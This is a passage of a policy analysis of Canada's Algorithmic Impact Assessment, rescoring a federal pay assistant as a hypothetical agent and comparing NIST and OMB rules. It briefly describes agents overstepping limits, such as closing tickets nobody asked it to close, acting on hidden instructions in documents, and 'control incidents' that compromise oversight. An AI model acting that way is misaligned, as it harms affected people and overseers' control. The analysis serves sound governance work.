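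Giving unknown answers the lowest score is cautious on mitigation questions, because a team that doesn't know whether its audit trail works gets no credit for it. But on risk questions, it means an unknown risk gets the same score as the lowest risk.

The rule may never apply to an emergent capability, because if nobody suspects that an agent can do something, the respondent will sincerely answer "No" and be wrong. The rule matters when an official realises that she doesn't know the answer. Suppose three risk questions each carry three points for "Yes", the true answer to all three is "Yes", and she can't tell. The project's true raw score is 104, but she records 95. After the deduction for safeguards, 104 points would become 88.4, or 52%, and leave the project at Level III. The recorded 95 puts it at Level II. Admitting that she doesn't know three answers has therefore removed the requirement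 for a human to make the final decision, and the project's score is the same as if her team had checked for all three risks and found none.

This also gives an official who wants a low impact level no reason to test an agent. An unanswered question already has the lowest score available, so testing can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

The revised form already takes a better approach on some questions by letting respondents say they don't know. They can answer "Unsure" on whether the training and testing data are representative of clients, and on whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination. They can also answer "Unknown" on the proportion of clients the system will affect. In each case they must explain why they don't know, so a reader at least learns that there is a gap. None of the questions about what the system can do offers such an option.

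Still, there is a reasonable case for the rule. At the design stage, a team may not have chosen a supplier or a model. Worst-case answers would push many harmless projects into Level III or IV, and officials would then learn to ignore the levels. If later assessments correct the early ones, a low first score does little harm.

### Whether later reviews correct the score

The second AIA will record some things that were unknown at the first. For example, a team that hasn't settled where its data will come from, or which clients the system will serve, will know both by launch. In its guidance, the Secretariat acknowledges that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development and gives this as a reason for regular reviews.

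A capability is different because time alone doesn't reveal it. If the team runs no new test and notices nothing between the two assessments, the answer is still unknown at the second, and the same rule gives it the same score. The team has to learn about the capability some other way before the score can be corrected.

Monitoring is the most promising candidate. The 2024 proposal would have departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, then use these records to fix problems. The records could reveal an agent that starts rejecting applications for a reason nobody gave it, because clients will complain and officers will overrule it. But the monitoring covers outcomes, mostly the decisions clients receive. It could miss an agent that reads files it doesn't need or sends a query to an outside website, because that agent may still produce a good recommendation.

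The duty to test before production could also help. The proposed wording extends to "other factors" that might unintentionally affect outcomes or infringe human rights. A determined official could read that as covering what the agent does with its tools, but others could measure only accuracy and bias on a sample of old cases.

A change in a system's functionality triggers a review, but the wording doesn't clearly require an update to the AIA when the department only learns more about what the system could already do. For example, a clerk might discover in March that an agent installed in January can change records as well as read them. A sensible manager would update the AIA anyway, but if she doesn't, the correction waits for the next scheduled review. The guidance lists a Level III or IV rating as one reason to review more often, so an unknown answer that lowers the level can also remove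 a reason for an earlier review.

Outside experts have a similar problem. The draft checklist in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers consider whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. These are the right things to check, and a good reviewer might well object to a "No" that no test supports, but Level I projects have no such reviewer.

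So the reply is right about facts that a project settles as it goes along, but it is much weaker for capabilities, because it depends on a test, an accident or a curious colleague revealing them.

### The questions closest to agency

Even a respondent who knows what her agent can do may struggle to record it on the form. Question 5.1, the most relevant one, offers five capabilities to tick: image and object recognition, text and speech analysis, risk assessment, content generation, and process optimization and workflow automation. A sixth box is for anything else.

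The definitions suit an earlier generation of software. For example, "content generation" means analysing data in order to "categorize, process, triage, personalize, and serve specific content", which describes a personalised web page better than a system that writes. An agent that reads a case, logs in to three databases and updates a record would probably count as workflow automation, and so would a script that forwards completed forms every night. The definition of risk assessment mentions systems that "in some cases trigger specific actions", and a careful respondent could write "autonomous agent" in the last box, but nothing prompts them to.

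The question on model type is no more helpful. Respondents choose between "discriminative" and "generative", and the examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes. Both are old statistical methods that are technically generative, but they will mean little to an official trying to describe a chatbot.

Question 6.6 is "Will the algorithm continue to learn and evolve as it is used?" For many language-model agents the accurate answer is "No", because the model's internal settings stay fixed after training. The agent's behaviour may still change if it keeps notes from earlier tasks, if a colleague connects a new tool, or if the vendor swaps the model. Only respondents who answer "Yes" go on to state whether they have a way to monitor the changes. A separate mitigation question covers monitoring for changes in performance, so a department that answers "No" can still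 get credit for monitoring, but its answer to question 6.6 won't show that the agent's behaviour may change.

Automation can be full, where the system makes the administrative decision, or partial, where it supports an officer with assessments, recommendations, intermediate decisions or other outputs. This distinction matters a great deal to the person whose benefit is at stake, but it barely reflects how freely the system acts before the decision is made. Partial automation includes both a program that prints a one-page summary for an officer and an agent that spends an hour searching databases, writing to employers and editing the case file before the officer signs the decision.

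The questionnaire treats connections similarly. "Will the system interface with other IT systems?" takes a yes or no, and "Yes" covers both read-only access to one table and the power to issue payments. A mitigation question gives credit for a closed system, with no connection to the internet, the intranet or anything else. This credit is justified because isolation really does limit an agent. But the form has no gradations between closed and open systems, and most useful agents operate in that range.

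Question 5.9 covers the department's process to grant, monitor and revoke "access permission to the system", which means people's access to the system. The form has no equivalent question about the system's own access to email, files and payments.

A subtler limit of the impact questions is that nearly all of them are about impacts "the decision could have". Respondents rate the effects on rights, health, economic interests and so on, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain each rating. If an agent processing a housing benefit sends one applicant's medical letter to another applicant, the harm comes from an action taken before the decision. A thoughtful respondent might include it under privacy, but the wording makes her more likely to think about the decision on the benefit.

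The audit questions are also limited to decisions. They cover whether the audit trail captures every recommendation or decision, the key decision points, and the exact version of the system behind each one. An agent could take forty steps before making a single recommendation. A department could answer all of these questions well without keeping the record of those steps that someone would need to investigate a misdirected letter.

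One open question comes close to addressing agentic capabilities. Respondents must describe how they will confine the system to the client needs they have identified. For an agent, a good answer would list its tools, its permissions and the actions it can't take. But the question appears among those about the reasons for automation, well before the questions about the system, and respondents can answer it with general assurances. For example, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps process employment insurance, the answer begins by calling strict adherence to the Secretariat's guidelines "crucial". That commits the department to following the guidelines, but it doesn't identify anything that would stop the model from acting outside the identified needs.

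### What the form leaves out

No question in the 2025 text directly covers the following:

- which tools the system can use, and whether it can change data or only read it
- which actions need a person's approval before the system takes them
- how much money it can spend, or how many messages it can send
- how long it can run before someone checks on it
- whether it can start other agents or give them instructions
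- whether the vendor can replace the model without the department's agreement
- what capability evaluations found, and which tools and settings the testers used

A respondent could volunteer any of this in a text box. Having it on record would be useful, but it wouldn't add points unless it also changed her answer to a scored question. Two agents with the same model, data and purpose could get the same impact level even if one wasn't allowed to spend any money and the other had no spending limit.

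The directive separately requires a security risk assessment, which explains some of these omissions, since tool permissions arguably belong there. But that assessment doesn't affect the impact score, so a worrying result would not by itself require an outside reviewer or a final decision by a human.

Respondents do report some test results. At the implementation stage, they state whether they have assessed the system's performance for clients of different ages, races, genders and abilities, whether they found differences, and whether those differences are justified. This is a good model for a question because it establishes whether anyone ran a test, what the test showed and what the department did about it. The Secretariat has applied it to fairness, the main worry about automated decisions when it designed the tool, but hasn't extended it to what a system can do.

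Departments may also have more power to test systems than is apparent from the form. Under the proposed directive, the government must keep the right to access and test proprietary systems, including every released version, and may authorise outsiders to review them. This right applies only when a specific audit, investigation, inspection or similar proceeding makes it necessary. A department that wants to explore a product before buying it would still have to negotiate access, and a vendor that runs its model only on its own servers may resist.

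In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group that works on AI governance and safety, argued that the government should go much further, with continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases for advanced systems. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group compared its proposed safeguards to those in nuclear power and aviation. They would be excessive for a model that sorts a backlog of benefit claims but less obviously so for an agent with access to payments, and the AIA's score doesn't reliably distinguish between them.

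Adding questions would be technically easy, because the form's source code keeps the questions and their weights in a single file. It is a little less clear who will make such decisions in future. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, part of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, is responsible for the tool and for overseeing departments' compliance. In September 2026 the government created Digital Transformation Canada, a new organisation that takes in the federal IT department and "selected functions" of the Secretariat. *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's announcement, mentions neither the AIA nor the directive. According to The Logic, the teams that are moving ran applications and virtual services, which suggests that the policy work will stay at the Secretariat. The new organisation will, however, bring in private-sector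 specialists on short assignments, partly to improve the public service's ability to evaluate new technology, and these specialists could help departments that have an unanswered question about an agent.

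## A completed Canadian assessment, rescored for an agent

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the federal procurement department, also handles federal employees' pay through Phoenix, a system that has caused errors for years. Nearly a decade after its launch, about 450,000 cases were waiting, some 150,000 of them for more than a year, according to The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named ‘Ava’ to help clear Phoenix pay*. PSPC has built an AI assistant to help its compensation advisors with the backlog. It published an AIA for the project on 18 April 2024 and last modified it on 5 March 2025, according to the Open Government Portal.

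The assistant collects the data on a case, compares it with collective agreements, directives and job aids, and writes a summary with recommendations. For example, it might flag an employee's recorded salary that doesn't match the collective agreement. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* states that the assistant supports advisors "without ever taking action itself". An advisor checks the analysis, decides what to do and makes the change. If the software made the change instead, it would be an agent. PSPC published every answer with its points, so anyone can work out how much the score would change.

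### How PSPC reached Level II

PSPC used version 0.10.0 of the form, which had a maximum raw impact score of 126, compared with 169 today. The maximums below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instructions for that version.

| Risk area | PSPC's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 8 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 0 | 7 |
| Impact | 15 | 42 |
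| Data | 31 | 44 |
| Raw impact score | 54 | 126 |

More than half of the points come from the questions about data. PSPC got four points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources, taking input from a connected device and interfacing with other IT systems. It got another six because the assistant analyses text, audio, images and video.

The system area had one question, about the system's capabilities, and no answer to it carried any points. PSPC ticked four boxes, none of which affected the score.

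At least one point in the score comes from a benefit. PSPC rated the effect on people's health and well-being as moderate, which is worth two points instead of one, because it expects advisors to have less repetitive work and less stress.

PSPC scored 38 out of 46 for mitigation, about a point above the 36.8 (80% of the maximum) needed for the 15% deduction for safeguards. (The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page of 28 May 2026 gives a maximum of 77 for the current form, so the deduction now starts at 62 points, not 60.) The current score is 54 × 0.85 = 45.9, which the form rounds to 46. That is 36% of the maximum, or Level II. Without the deduction it would have been 43%, also Level II.

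### Plans, explanations and closed systems

PSPC completed the form at the design stage, so most of the mitigation questions were about the future. Only three of the 38 points are clearly for something already done: two for assigning responsibility for the system and one for an agreement on sharing personal information. One more is for a privacy assessment that the team either has done or will do. The other 34, including 12 for the audit trail, are for consultations the team plans to hold, processes it plans to set up and features it expects the system to have.

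This is reasonable, since a design-stage form can hardly require a finished audit trail, but it can produce odd comparisons. The immigration department used the same version of the form for a tool that sorts work permit applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones. That tool follows rules written by staff and uses no AI, and the department assessed it at the implementation stage. According to the Government of Canada's published results, it had a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, two points short of the deduction. Its current score therefore stayed at 52, six points higher than the AI assistant's, even though the assistant's team was mostly describing plans.

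PSPC also answered that the algorithmic process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, which added no points. Elsewhere in the form, it gives as a reason that each recommendation comes with the steps that led to it, and advisors can review and correct them. That may well be enough for an advisor who knows the pay rules and has the case in front of her. But the record doesn't identify the underlying model, and version 0.10.0 had no question about it, so a reader can't judge how faithfully those steps reflect what the model did.

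Two other answers seem to conflict. PSPC answered "Yes" when asked whether the assistant would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points, and "Yes" when asked whether information would stay within a closed system with no outside connections, which added one mitigation point. Perhaps the team extracts data from Phoenix and then processes it in an isolated environment, which would make both answers reasonable. The employment insurance team gave the same pair of answers in the Government of Canada's results for its own model, which suggests that the conflict is at least partly due to the questions' wording.

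An earlier version of the pay assessment, also published by the Government of Canada, covers the assistant when it ran only on synthetic data (invented records made to look like real ones). In that version, PSPC answered "No" to the closed-system question, but every other scored answer was the same. Moving from synthetic data to real employees' pay data therefore left the raw score at 54 and raised the mitigation score from 37 to 38. The team most likely answered the risk questions for the system it intended to build. That is a sensible way to use a design-stage form, but it means the score can't show when the assistant started using real data.

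The pay assessment gives only one measured result, a 22% reduction in the time advisors spend on a case, and no error rate. The employment insurance team reported that its model correctly identifies claims with no change in benefits 90% of the time, but it put that figure in a text box, where it had no effect on the score.

### The same project as an agent

The real assistant has moved some way towards automation. In its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) update, the Government of Canada says the assistant automates routine tasks for advisors. The radio station CKOM reported that the assistant had processed more than 4,300 backlog transactions with the help of 30 advisors, in tests planned around three types of transaction. An official told The Hill Times that simpler cases would be "first passed by machines, reviewed by humans". None of these accounts describes the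 assistant filing a transaction without an advisor, so the agent rescored here is hypothetical.

Suppose it reads a case, works out the correction and enters it in Phoenix, and advisors see only the cases it refers to them. Some answers have to change and others depend on the respondent's judgement, so the table gives two readings. The lighter one changes only the answers that the new design forces to change. The heavier one assumes a cautious respondent who thinks pay errors can do real damage.

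| Question | Assistant | Agent, lighter reading | Agent, heavier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of automation | Partial: 2 | Full: 4 | Full: 4 |
| Category of decision | None recorded: 0 | One category: 1 | One category: 1 |
| Are the impacts reversible? | Likely: 2 | Likely: 2 | Difficult: 3 |
| How long do they last? | Brief: 1 | Brief: 1 | Months: 2 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Little: 1 | Little: 1 | Moderate: 2 |
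| Effect on economic interests | Little: 1 | Little: 1 | High: 3 |
| Are the stakes very high? | No: 0 | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| Is the process difficult to interpret? | No: 0 | No: 0 | Yes: 3 |
| All other risk answers | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| **Raw impact score** | **54 (43%)** | **57 (45%)** | **69 (55%)** |
| **Score after the deduction** | **45.9 (36%)** | **48.5 (38%)** | **58.7 (47%)** |

Most of these values appear in the published assessments, but a few are inferences. Subtracting the maximums for the other questions from the impact area's 42 points leaves four for full automation. Each step up the impact scales seems to add one point, which gives three points each for "high" and "difficult to reverse". The two algorithm questions are worth six points together, and the table's split of three each is an assumption.

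On the lighter reading, letting the software change people's pay adds three points out of 126, and the agent is at Level II with or without the deduction. On the heavier reading, the agent is at Level III before the deduction and Level II after it. To reach Level III after the deduction, the agent would need a raw score of about 75, which is 21 points more than the assistant's.

Under the heavier reading, the level depends on the mitigation score. An agent that writes to Phoenix can't easily claim to be a closed system, which lowers the score from 38 to 37, still just enough for the deduction. If the team also had to admit that the audit trail wouldn't show an authorised decision-maker, because nobody authorises each transaction, the score would drop to 36 and the agent would move to Level III. But PSPC had answered "No" on whether employees would have a way to challenge a decision, and planning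 one would earn two points and restore the deduction. That would be a real improvement for employees, but it wouldn't stop the agent from filing a wrong transaction.

This result could change with the answer to another question, which asks whether the project will have major impacts on staff numbers or roles. PSPC answered "No", but an agent that does the advisors' filing might well require a "Yes", and none of these assessments shows how many points that adds. Six more points would bring the heavier reading to the edge of Level III, even with the deduction.

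In a design between the two, the agent could prepare the whole transaction and file it as soon as an advisor clicks "approve". PSPC could still call this partial automation, because an officer makes the decision, and the score could stay at 54. The score would be the same whether the advisor spent ten minutes or ten seconds on each case.

### Risks that leave the score unchanged

The respondent in this exercise knows exactly what the agent does and answers honestly. The score still barely changes, because few of the form's questions have different answers for an agent.

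Access to Phoenix is the clearest example. The assistant already gets four points for interfacing with other systems, the most that question can add, so an agent with permission to change pay records would get the same four. The other data answers also stay the same. The data area, which supplied most of the assistant's score, therefore gives the same score to an assistant that only advises and an agent that acts.

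Version 0.10.0 also had no question about how many transactions a system could file or how quickly. An advisor who misreads a directive makes mistakes one case at a time, and a colleague may notice, but an agent could apply the same misreading to every similar case overnight. If it filed corrections for all 150,000 of the oldest cases and got 99% of them right, 1,500 employees' cases would still be wrong. The current form has a question about the proportion of clients affected, which helps somewhat, but it doesn't cover speed.

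The assistant reads documents, and a document can contain instructions written to mislead it. Such instructions would probably lead the assistant to give bad advice, which an advisor could catch, but they could lead the agent to make a payment. PSPC's assessment already has the maximum six points for analysing unstructured data, so this risk doesn't raise the score either. In the revised form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat added a question about whether malicious actors are especially likely to exploit the system, and the answer for a pay agent would probably be "Yes".

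PSPC's reasons for some low ratings would also be false for an agent, even if the ratings stayed the same. It judged the effects likely to be reversible partly because advisors have "full oversight and total control" and can correct a wrong transaction. An agent's errors might be just as correctable in principle, but someone would have to notice them first, and that may be the employee. A reviewer who read the explanations would see the problem, but the score depends only on the selected option.

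### What Level II allows

Under the Level II requirements that PSPC published with its score, "decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement." The entry for "Approval for the system to operate" is "None". PSPC would still have the other Level II duties, such as getting an outside expert's review.

PSPC therefore chose to have a person make the decisions in the pay project. The directive didn't require this for the assistant and wouldn't require it for an agent that stayed at Level II. PSPC would have to update the AIA before replacing the assistant with an agent, because the system's functionality would have changed. But the new assessment could produce the same level and duties, so the level alone wouldn't show that a person had stopped making the decisions.

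Most pay corrections are less serious than a refused asylum claim, and a band that permits automation for moderate-impact decisions is reasonable. Many employees who have waited a year for their money might prefer a fast agent that is occasionally wrong. But Level II treats such an agent like the assistant, without requiring anyone to show how often the agent is wrong.

### Canada's 2026 guide to agents

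The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, deals directly with this kind of change. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy, which are separate from the AIA's four impact levels, and illustrates them with software that schedules a meeting. The same autonomy levels can easily be applied to pay.

| Autonomy level in the guide | Scheduling a meeting | A pay equivalent | Points for type of automation |
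|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests times; a person sends the invitation | Recommends a correction; an advisor files it | 2 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Drafts an invitation for approval | Drafts the transaction for approval | 2 |
| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting and notifies the user | Files the transaction and notifies an advisor | 4 |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes, reschedules within limits and refers exceptions to a person | Watches for new discrepancies, corrects them and refers exceptions to an advisor | 4 |

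Version 0.10.0 reduces these four levels to two answers, scored two points apart, and the current form offers the same two answers. An agent could therefore go from filing the cases it receives to looking for cases itself without changing the answer.

The guide adds two principles for agents. Bounded autonomy means tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. The government recommends read-only access by default, with permission to edit or act only for the step that needs it. It also recommends a plain list of what the agent can and can't do. Recoverability means staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly restore a safe state. Designers should assume that someone may eventually compromise the agent, its tools or its credentials.

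One of the guide's illustrative cases shows why a stated intention is not enough. A team designs an agent only to draft replies to service requests. But certain actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as closed, so during a busy period the agent starts closing requests that nobody has finished handling. If the team had written on a form that its agent never takes action itself, it would have believed the answer, but the answer would have been wrong. In the better version, the agent lacks permission to change a request's status, and any attempt to do so pauses the agent and alerts the staff. A pay team could run a similar check by giving the assistant test cases and looking for changes in a copy of the pay records.

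Some of the guide's advice has a counterpart on the form that PSPC used, but the match is often loose.

| Advice in the guide | Nearest scored question in version 0.10.0 | PSPC's points |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's data, tools and permissions | Is information used within a closed system? | 1 for mitigation |
| Have a person confirm actions that change records | Can people override the system's decisions? | 2 for mitigation |
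| Make actions reversible | Are the decision's impacts reversible? | 2 for risk |
| Test with worst-case and actively hostile inputs | Are there processes to test datasets for bias and other unexpected outcomes? | 2 for mitigation |
| Log all actions where the agent can't alter the record | Does the audit trail record all recommendations or decisions? | 2 for mitigation |
| Keep a stop mechanism outside the agent | None | None |
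| Name the person accountable for the agent | Has the institution assigned accountability for the system? | 2 for mitigation |
| Reassess when tools, data, permissions or scope change | Is there a log of changes to the model and system? | 2 for mitigation |

Accountability is the closest match. The question on overriding decisions is a weaker match, because an override can come after the agent has acted, while the government's guide puts the check before the action. The guide recommends a confirmation step for anything that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates records, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. A pay transaction would probably not qualify for that exception, so the guide recommends a human check at the point where Level II allows a department to remove it.

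The testing advice goes furthest beyond the form. PSPC earned its two points for testing datasets, which it could do without running the assistant. Testing with hostile inputs means running the agent and watching what it does, so it can reveal behaviour that the team didn't know about. The government also recommends starting in a controlled environment and expanding gradually. But it sets no pass mark, doesn't require an independent tester and doesn't specify which result should stop a deployment. The guide also doesn't require departments to publish what they find. The AIA is better in that respect, because publication allows an outsider to check PSPC's arithmetic.

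The guide is advisory. Most of its practical recommendations are plain instructions, such as to keep logs of the tools an agent uses, and a minority use "should". A few use "must", for example on monitoring an agent's security and accuracy, but the guide attaches no penalty or approval step to them. It refers departments to the directive and to their legal, privacy and security obligations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive is binding, and it makes a senior official responsible for the AIA and for the duties that come with its impact level. An official who turned the pay assistant into an agent would have to complete the AIA again. If the result was still Level II, she could leave out the confirmation step, the hostile tests and the stop switch without breaching that level's requirements.

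## NIST's risk framework and US federal impact assessments

Canada's binding duties depend on a scored form, while its advice on testing agents is in a guide with no penalty for ignoring it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops standards and measurement methods, publishes a voluntary framework that can accommodate many test results. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, requires both an impact assessment and a test, but only for some uses of AI.

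### NIST's four functions

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 "for voluntary use" by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its core lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as having decided and documented how much risk it will tolerate. The outcomes are grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and training. Map covers the system's purpose, setting and possible effects. Measure covers tests and other ways to assess and track risks, and Manage covers what the organisation does about those risks.

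The outcomes carry no points, so they produce no total score or impact level. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. An organisation can choose the outcomes that suit it and doesn't have to submit the result to anyone. NIST is now revising the framework.

### The pay agent under Map and Measure

The hypothetical pay agent from the Canadian example, which files corrections itself, shows where a test could fit into the framework. Under Map, its team would record what the agent is for, where it will run, which tasks it performs, what kind of model it uses, the limits of its knowledge and how people will oversee its output. The team would then estimate the likelihood and size of each effect from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and any other data it has, including a test result if somebody already has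 one. By the end of Map, the team should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

New tests belong under Measure. The team chooses metrics for the risks it has listed, starting with the most serious, and documents any risk that it can't or won't measure. It should demonstrate the agent's performance in conditions like those of the pay office, check that the agent fails safely on cases beyond its knowledge, and assess its security. Independent assessors, or colleagues who didn't build the agent, should take part. If the agent changed records without instruction in 3 of 500 trials, the team could report that result under Measure, but Canada's form has no scored question for it.

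The framework also handles unknowns better than Canada's form does. NIST states in its introduction that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is high or low. A pay team following the framework would leave a visible gap in its records, whereas a team using Canada's form would select the lowest score.

But the team decides how much to measure. Suppose one team runs the agent on 100 randomly chosen old cases and another runs it on 3,000, and neither finds an error. If the agent gets each case wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the usual upper limit for the error rate after a test without errors:

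e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit on the error rate is 2.95% for the team that tested 100 cases and 0.1% for the team that tested 3,000. Across the 150,000 oldest cases in the backlog, the teams can't rule out about 4,400 and 150 wrong transactions, respectively. Both could fairly report that they had measured the agent's performance and documented the result.

The Measure function also starts from the risks listed under Map, so a team won't choose a metric for an ability it doesn't suspect. But one of its outcomes calls for a process to regularly identify unanticipated and emergent risks, partly from how the system performs in use.

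### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST published a companion to the framework for generative AI, known as AI 600-1, under an executive order from President Biden. It covers 12 risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- false answers that the model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental damage
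- harmful bias, or outputs that become too uniform
- poor arrangements between people and AI, such as too much reliance on it
- misinformation and disinformation
- weaker information security
- breaches of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- problems with components from other suppliers

Most entries on the list concern what a model produces. Information security comes closest to covering agents, because it includes hidden instructions like those that hijacked the Comet browser agent. The entry on outside components also matters to a department that rents its model. However, the list has no separate category for an agent that exceeds its permissions without an attacker, as happened with the Medicare portal.

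The profile suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to an outcome in the framework. For example, NIST suggests organisations set minimum performance thresholds and review them before approving deployment. It also suggests that, before developing a highly capable model, they plan periodic capability evaluations to test for dangerous weapons knowledge and offensive cyber capabilities. But NIST doesn't supply the thresholds, and it accepts that not every action suits every organisation.

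Pre-deployment testing is one of four subjects that the profile covers in more detail. In 2024, NIST thought existing tests could be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to the setting where people would use the system. It warned that success at video games or professional exams doesn't guarantee valid results in real work. It recommended adding field tests, public feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

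The profile gives little direct help with agents. *NIST AI 600-1*, a reference page that tracks the document, reported in early 2026 that NIST had neither updated the profile nor announced an extension for agents. A diligent team could still apply the suggested actions to an agent, but would have to work out what to test about the agent's tools, permissions and long sequences of actions.

### NIST's newer work on testing and agents

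NIST has begun to fill this gap with separate documents. Some come from the centre that the government created as the AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the centre deals only with systems smarter than people.

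*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most substantial new document on agents. Its ten voluntary practices cover technical controls, monitoring, shutdown, evidence, and notice to affected parties and the government. They apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, and may also apply to deployers. They therefore cover the period before production, which Canada's AIA leaves out.

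The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits, whether explicit or implicit. A questionnaire could use this definition almost unchanged to ask whether testers had ever seen such an incident, and under what conditions.

Most of the practices cover preparing for and responding to incidents. They don't specify which abilities a buyer should test for or which results are acceptable. The security writer Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Services Australia's experience gives some support to this criticism, because voluntary coordination with affected parties depends on the company that caused the incident.

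NIST unveiled its AI Technology Evaluation platform in July 2026. The platform uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers would find it harder to train a model for the test if they hadn't seen the data. An agency could use the grades to help choose a model, but it would still have to test the agent it builds.

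In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and of defences against them. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. The work is at several different stages:

| NIST work | Date | Status | What it offers someone assessing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Final; revision under way | Outcomes that test results can support |
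| Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | Final | Suggested tests, mostly of models |
| Report on monitoring after deployment (AI 800-4) | March 2026 | Published | A map of gaps in current monitoring |
| AI Technology Evaluation | July 2026 | Unveiled | Grades for models in selected areas |
| Key practices for incidents | October 2026 | Version 1.0; voluntary | Controls, monitoring and reporting |
| Classification of attacks | November 2026 | Draft; comments close on 18 December | Shared terms for attacks and defences |
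| Security controls for agents | None set in early 2026 | Planned | Possibly a list of specific safeguards |

### The argument over flexibility

NIST leaves so much to users because the amount of risk that is tolerable depends on the use, the law and the organisation, and because a small firm can't do everything a large one can. Experts also disagree about how to measure many AI risks reliably, and the technology changes faster than a standard can, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 showed.

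These are good reasons not to prescribe one test for everybody, but they don't justify letting an organisation with a risky agent skip testing. Selbst expects assessments to improve design only in organisations that already feel a social obligation, and this applies especially to a voluntary framework. An organisation that would rather not know what its agent can do may ignore the framework or choose a test it expects to pass.

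A government can require a test without prescribing the method, as OMB has done for some federal uses of AI.

### When a federal agency must test

In April 2025 OMB replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in one of six areas:

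- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

This definition fits agents better than Canada's rule does because it includes the word "action". It can cover the misdirected medical letter, which harms someone's privacy without any administrative decision. OMB's explanation of risk includes background tasks and cases where the software silently declines to act. OMB has no separate rules for agents, but its definition of AI covers systems with any degree of autonomy.

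OMB also lists 15 purposes and presumes that AI used for any of them is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the agency's action. One is determining the terms of federal employment, including pay. An official who thinks a particular use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

Whether an AI use counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on the meaning of "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most AI used to evaluate job applicants is not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result provides the justification for the decision.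 OPM had to add that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, because OMB allows a use to be found high-impact with or without such oversight.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. He told FedScoop that AI which summarises and recommends candidates is likely to influence who gets the job, yet agencies can use it without the required safeguards. He had seen the same reasoning in several agencies' public lists of AI uses.

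If a US agency ran the Canadian pay project and applied OPM's reasoning to it, the three designs would come out roughly like this:

| Design | Result on the Canadian form PSPC used | Likely result under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends; an advisor checks and files | Level II | Not high-impact; no compulsory test |
| The agent prepares the transaction; an advisor clicks "approve" | Level II | Depends on how carefully the advisor reviews it |
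| The agent files the transaction itself | Level II after the deduction for safeguards | High-impact; test and assessment compulsory |

The American rule distinguishes systems that advise from systems that act much more sharply than the Canadian score does. In cases between the two, a ten-second glance by an official shouldn't count as an independent review, but the agency itself decides whether its officials were diligent enough.

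The rule is also partly circular, because an agency doesn't have to test until someone has classified the use as high-impact, and that person may have to decide without the information a test would provide. For example, an official might classify an assistant that summarises internal reports as low-impact because she doesn't know that it can also open personnel files and email them. OMB tells agencies to consider the AI's specific output and potential risks, and a Chief AI Officer can reverse the classification at any time, but both safeguards depend on someone suspecting that the assistant can do this.

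### What the test and the assessment contain

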